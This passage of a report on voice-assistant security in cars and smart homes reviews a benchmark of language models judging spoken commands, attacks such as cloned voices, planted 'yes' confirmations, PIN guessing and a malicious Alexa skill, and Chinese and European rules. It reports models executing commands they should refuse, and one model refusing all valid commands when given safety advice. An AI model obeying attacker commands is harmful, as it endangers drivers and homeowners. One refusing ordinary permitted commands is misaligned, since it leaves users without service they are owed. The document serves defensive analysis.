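The three larger models recognised all 16 emergencies, and the other differences between them are too small to rank them. One Llama model missed 8 of the emergencies and the other missed 4.

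Llama 3.2 3B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B because it executed so few commands. It ran only 18 in the whole test, and 6 of those were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B ran 54, of which 22 were wrong. At least a third of the commands each model executed were therefore mistakes, compared with 5% to 7% for the larger models. In everyday use the share would be lower for all the models, because most real commands are harmless and most of the test's commands were not.

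Counting false executions also misses cases where a model should refuse a command but asks for confirmation instead. Each Gemini model failed to refuse in 13 of the 57 scenarios that called for refusal, though most of its responses in those cases still kept the command from running immediately. If the car accepts a spoken confirmation, an attacker can get the command to run by adding a "yes".

### Why refusing everything looks safe

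Afroze and colleagues also compared three sets of instructions for Llama 3.2 3B. The first listed only the seven decisions and the answer format. The second added general advice about vehicle safety. The third, the full policy, gave rules for choosing between the decisions based on the speaker, the vehicle and the available functions.

| Instructions | Alignment | False executions, of 161 | Valid commands refused, of 41 |
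|---|---|---|---|
| List of decisions only | 29.2% | 3 | 37 |
| General safety advice | 28.2% | 0 | 41 |
| Full policy | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |

With general safety advice, the model made no false executions, but it refused all 41 commands that it should have carried out. A program that refused every command would also make no false executions, and it would get the same score as the model, 28.2%, because 57 of the 202 scenarios call for refusal.

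The full policy improved alignment by about 11 percentage points, but false executions rose from three with the bare list to six. Some increase is hard to avoid when a model approves more commands. A carmaker could advertise a low number of false executions for an assistant that hardly does anything, so buyers and regulators also need to see how often it wrongly refuses commands. The comparison covers only one small model, and a stronger one might gain more from the policy or need it less.

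### What the test takes for granted

The scenarios treat the transcript, the speaker's role and authentication, and any replay warning as correct, but much of the research on voice attacks is about ways to make those inputs wrong. The test's scores therefore show how well an assistant judges commands when these inputs are correct, but not how well it would withstand an audio attack.

Afroze and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves, following the same policy they gave the models, and no outside reviewers checked the answers. Alignment therefore measures how well a model applies that policy, and another carmaker might reasonably write a different one. The scenarios are also single written commands, without the noise and half-finished sentences of a real conversation.

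The larger models made very few errors, so their true error rates are uncertain. A model with 2 false executions in 161 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 4.4% in similar scenarios, and even a model with none could have a true rate near 2%. Because the group chose scenarios near the boundaries between decisions, it warns against treating these rates as the probability of an incident on the road.

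GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models newer than these five are already available and may well score higher. Even a perfect score on 202 scenarios would not justify leaving the final decision to a model, because an attacker can keep trying wordings that the test did not include.

### Fixed rules outside the model

Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer should check permissions and the state of the vehicle before any function runs. In its simplest form, the car acts only if two conditions hold:

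$$\text{run} = [\text{model decides to execute}] \;\wedge\; [\text{fixed rules permit the function}]$$

Because the rules can block a command that the model approved but can never run one that it rejected, adding them can only reduce the number of false executions. However, a badly written rule also blocks commands that should work.

Eslami and Yu give a further reason to keep this check simple. Their check is stateless, meaning it keeps no information from one decision to the next, so an attacker cannot gradually distort its decisions by planting false information in its memory.

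A speed interlock is such a rule, which blocks certain functions when the car's speed or gear indicates that the car is moving. It helps against attacks by sound because a recording that imitates the driver's voice cannot easily falsify the speed or gear. Someone who has broken into the car's internal network might be able to fake the speed, but could probably also operate the locks directly, without the assistant.

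If an interlock checks only that the car's speed is zero, a stranger on the pavement could open the doors at a red light by shouting a command. Requiring the car to be in Park closes that gap. The interlock also has to apply to the function itself, not to a particular phrase, or a request for "all lights" can get round it, as happened in some Chinese cars.

The model's answer can also be unreadable. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the required format in 8.9% of its answers, although the researchers could still recover the decision every time. In a car, the fixed layer should treat any unreadable answer as a refusal.

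If the rules are precise enough, an ordinary program can apply most of them without a language model, because speed, gear, seat and available functions are already numbers or short labels. The program needs the model mainly to work out which function the speaker wants and whether the request is ambiguous.

### PINs, phones and buttons

Homes have no equivalent of highway speed as a reason to refuse a command, so fixed rules for home devices usually require proof that the owner approves. A spoken PIN is the cheapest form of proof because it needs no extra hardware, but the owner has to say it out loud, so others may overhear it.

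Guessing is the easier problem to solve. A maker can limit wrong attempts, which Alexa did in the 2019 tests and the August lock did not. With three guesses at a random four-digit PIN, an attacker has a 0.03% chance of success. But the count of wrong attempts must not reset too easily. If it returns to zero whenever the owner enters the right PIN, and the owner does so once a day, an attacker can make two wrong guesses every day without triggering the limit. In a year the attacker can try 730 codes, for a 7.3% chance of success. Guessing is much easier when people choose a birthday or 1234.

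Overhearing is harder to prevent. Visitors, children and anyone behind a thin wall may hear the PIN, and a hijacked camera may record it. The malicious Alexa skill that posed as the assistant received everything volunteers said to it, so the attacker would also have received any PIN they spoke. A recording of the owner saying the command and then the PIN defeats both voice recognition and the PIN check.

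By a rough estimate, about 1.2% of cloned commands would get past both a voice match and VoShield. If the device also required a PIN and the attacker had three random guesses, the rate would fall to about four in a million. An attacker who had heard the PIN would still succeed about 1.2% of the time.

A spoken "yes" protects even less, as the Echo that gave itself orders and the hidden instructions to Gemini showed. But it does help against honest mistakes. If the car asks "Turn off the headlights?", a driver who meant the reading lights can say no.

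Confirmation on a second device is stronger because it does not depend on the speaker's microphone. The smart speaker sends the request to the owner's phone, which shows the exact action and waits for a fingerprint or a tap. An attacker cannot provide either by aiming ultrasound, a laser or a cloned voice at the speaker. However, the owner can still approve a request out of habit, and a driver should not be reaching for a phone in traffic.

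| Safeguard | What the attacker still needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or Park interlock | A parked car | Protects only the functions on its list |
| Spoken PIN | The PIN, or a recording of it | Everyone nearby can hear it |
| Spoken "yes" | One more word | Stops mistakes, not attackers |
| Confirmation on a phone | The owner's approval or unlocked phone | Slow, and distracting while driving |
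| Physical control only | A hand on the switch | Excludes people who rely on voice |

The last drawback is a real objection to banning voice control of locks altogether, because opening a door by voice may be the main reason someone who cannot easily reach it owns the device. Requiring a tap on a phone or a wheelchair-mounted button would preserve more of that benefit than a ban. These safeguards are not worth the trouble for weather, music and most lights.

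### What China's drafts would require

China's industry ministry opened a draft standard for exterior vehicle lighting to comments on 20 October 2026. According to DoNews' *工信部公开征求意见* (2026), the draft would ban voice commands that switch off the lamps it lists, and would ban all gesture control of those lamps. Drivers could still switch lamps on by voice, but the car would then have to indicate where the manual switch is.

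As reported, the ban applies at any speed, so it goes further than Lynk & Co's own fix. It would also work against attackers, because the car would not have to decide who was speaking. An attacker could still turn lights on. That is usually safer than turning them off, but it might dazzle other drivers, and the driver would then need the manual switch.

The draft is not yet law. 杭州网's *首次明确:L3级以下车辆禁止安装"小蓝灯* (2026) reports that comments close on 19 December 2026 and that the standard is expected to take effect next year. China National Radio's *智驾“小蓝灯”谁能装？* (2026) gives the planned date as 1 January 2028.

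A better-known draft, the revision of the standard GB 4094, would require physical controls for 19 functions so that drivers can find and use them without looking, 黄 reports. The functions include the horn, gear selection, indicators, wipers and windows, according to China.com's *多家车企将回归实体按键* (2026). Each control would need a working area of at least 10 by 10 millimetres, and the driver would have to feel or hear that it had responded.

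This requirement would help a driver recover from a wrong command, but it does not by itself stop the car from carrying one out. A car with a working window switch can still open the window in response to a voice on the radio. The requirement addresses the danger of relying on a screen or an assistant, but does not specify who may use the assistant.

GB 4094 was still open for comment in August, with a planned start date of 1 July 2027. 慧眼看车's *2026年10月汽车行业标准法规更新一览* (2026) does not list it among the standards finalised between late September and the end of October, so carmakers were probably still working from a draft this autumn.

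Four Chinese government bodies proposed a related notice on 10 October. Cars with touch controls for lights, wipers or defrosting would also need physical controls for those functions, according to the financial news site JRJ. Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026) reports that carmakers would have to submit more technical detail on innovative designs for new models from 1 January 2027, and for models already approved before 1 July. These designs include new forms of human-machine interaction, which could cover voice.

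China approved a new edition of its general vehicle safety standard, GB 7258-2026, in August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *明年7月实施！《机动车运行安全技术条件》强制性国标发布* (段, 2026) lists virtual controls among the subjects the standard regulates, but mentions no rule on voice commands. Ji Xuehong, an automotive researcher at North China University of Technology, told 段 that carmakers can meet some of the standard's software requirements with remote updates, while hardware changes take much longer. Similarly, a carmaker can add a voice-control interlock to cars already on the road with a remote update, but adding a missing physical switch has to wait for the next model.

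### Cybersecurity law in Europe

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks before they can sell a type of car in the countries that apply it. In the European Union it has covered all new cars since July 2024. The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do this, from listing threats to rating their likelihood and harm. Many carmakers use the standard to show that they comply with the regulation.

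Neither text sets a rule for spoken commands. The regulation's list of example threats includes manipulated remote keys and infected storage media, but not a voice from a loudspeaker. According to Eslami and Yu, both frameworks focus on hardware interfaces, internal networks, diagnostic ports and remote connections, and assume that components behave predictably. That assumption fits a language model poorly, because the model can interpret the same request in different ways.

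However, the duty to assess risks is general. A carmaker that connects an assistant to the door locks has created a new way into the car, and would struggle to defend a risk assessment that left it out. The regulation leaves the choice of safeguards to the carmaker, so one can require the car to be in Park and another can accept any voice at any speed, provided that each can justify its choice.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to smart speakers but generally excludes cars covered by vehicle approval rules. Under the text adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. Products must then prevent unauthorised access by suitable means, such as authentication. The act lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes as "important" products, along with smart door locks and alarm systems.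 Makers of these products must apply recognised standards in full or have an outside body assess the product.

The act therefore singles out voice assistants and smart locks, but it does not specify what a smart speaker must check before it unlocks a door on a spoken command. That will depend largely on the technical standards and on how strictly authorities interpret "unauthorised access", which seems clearly to include a command spoken through a window by someone outside.

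Britain's rules for connected consumer products, in force since April 2024, ban universal default passwords, require a contact for reporting security flaws and make sellers state how long updates will continue, but they do not cover spoken commands.

The European standard behind those rules, ETSI EN 303 645, calls for protection against repeated guessing only when the guesses come through a network interface. That leaves out the program that spoke one PIN after another to the August lock, because its guesses came through a microphone.
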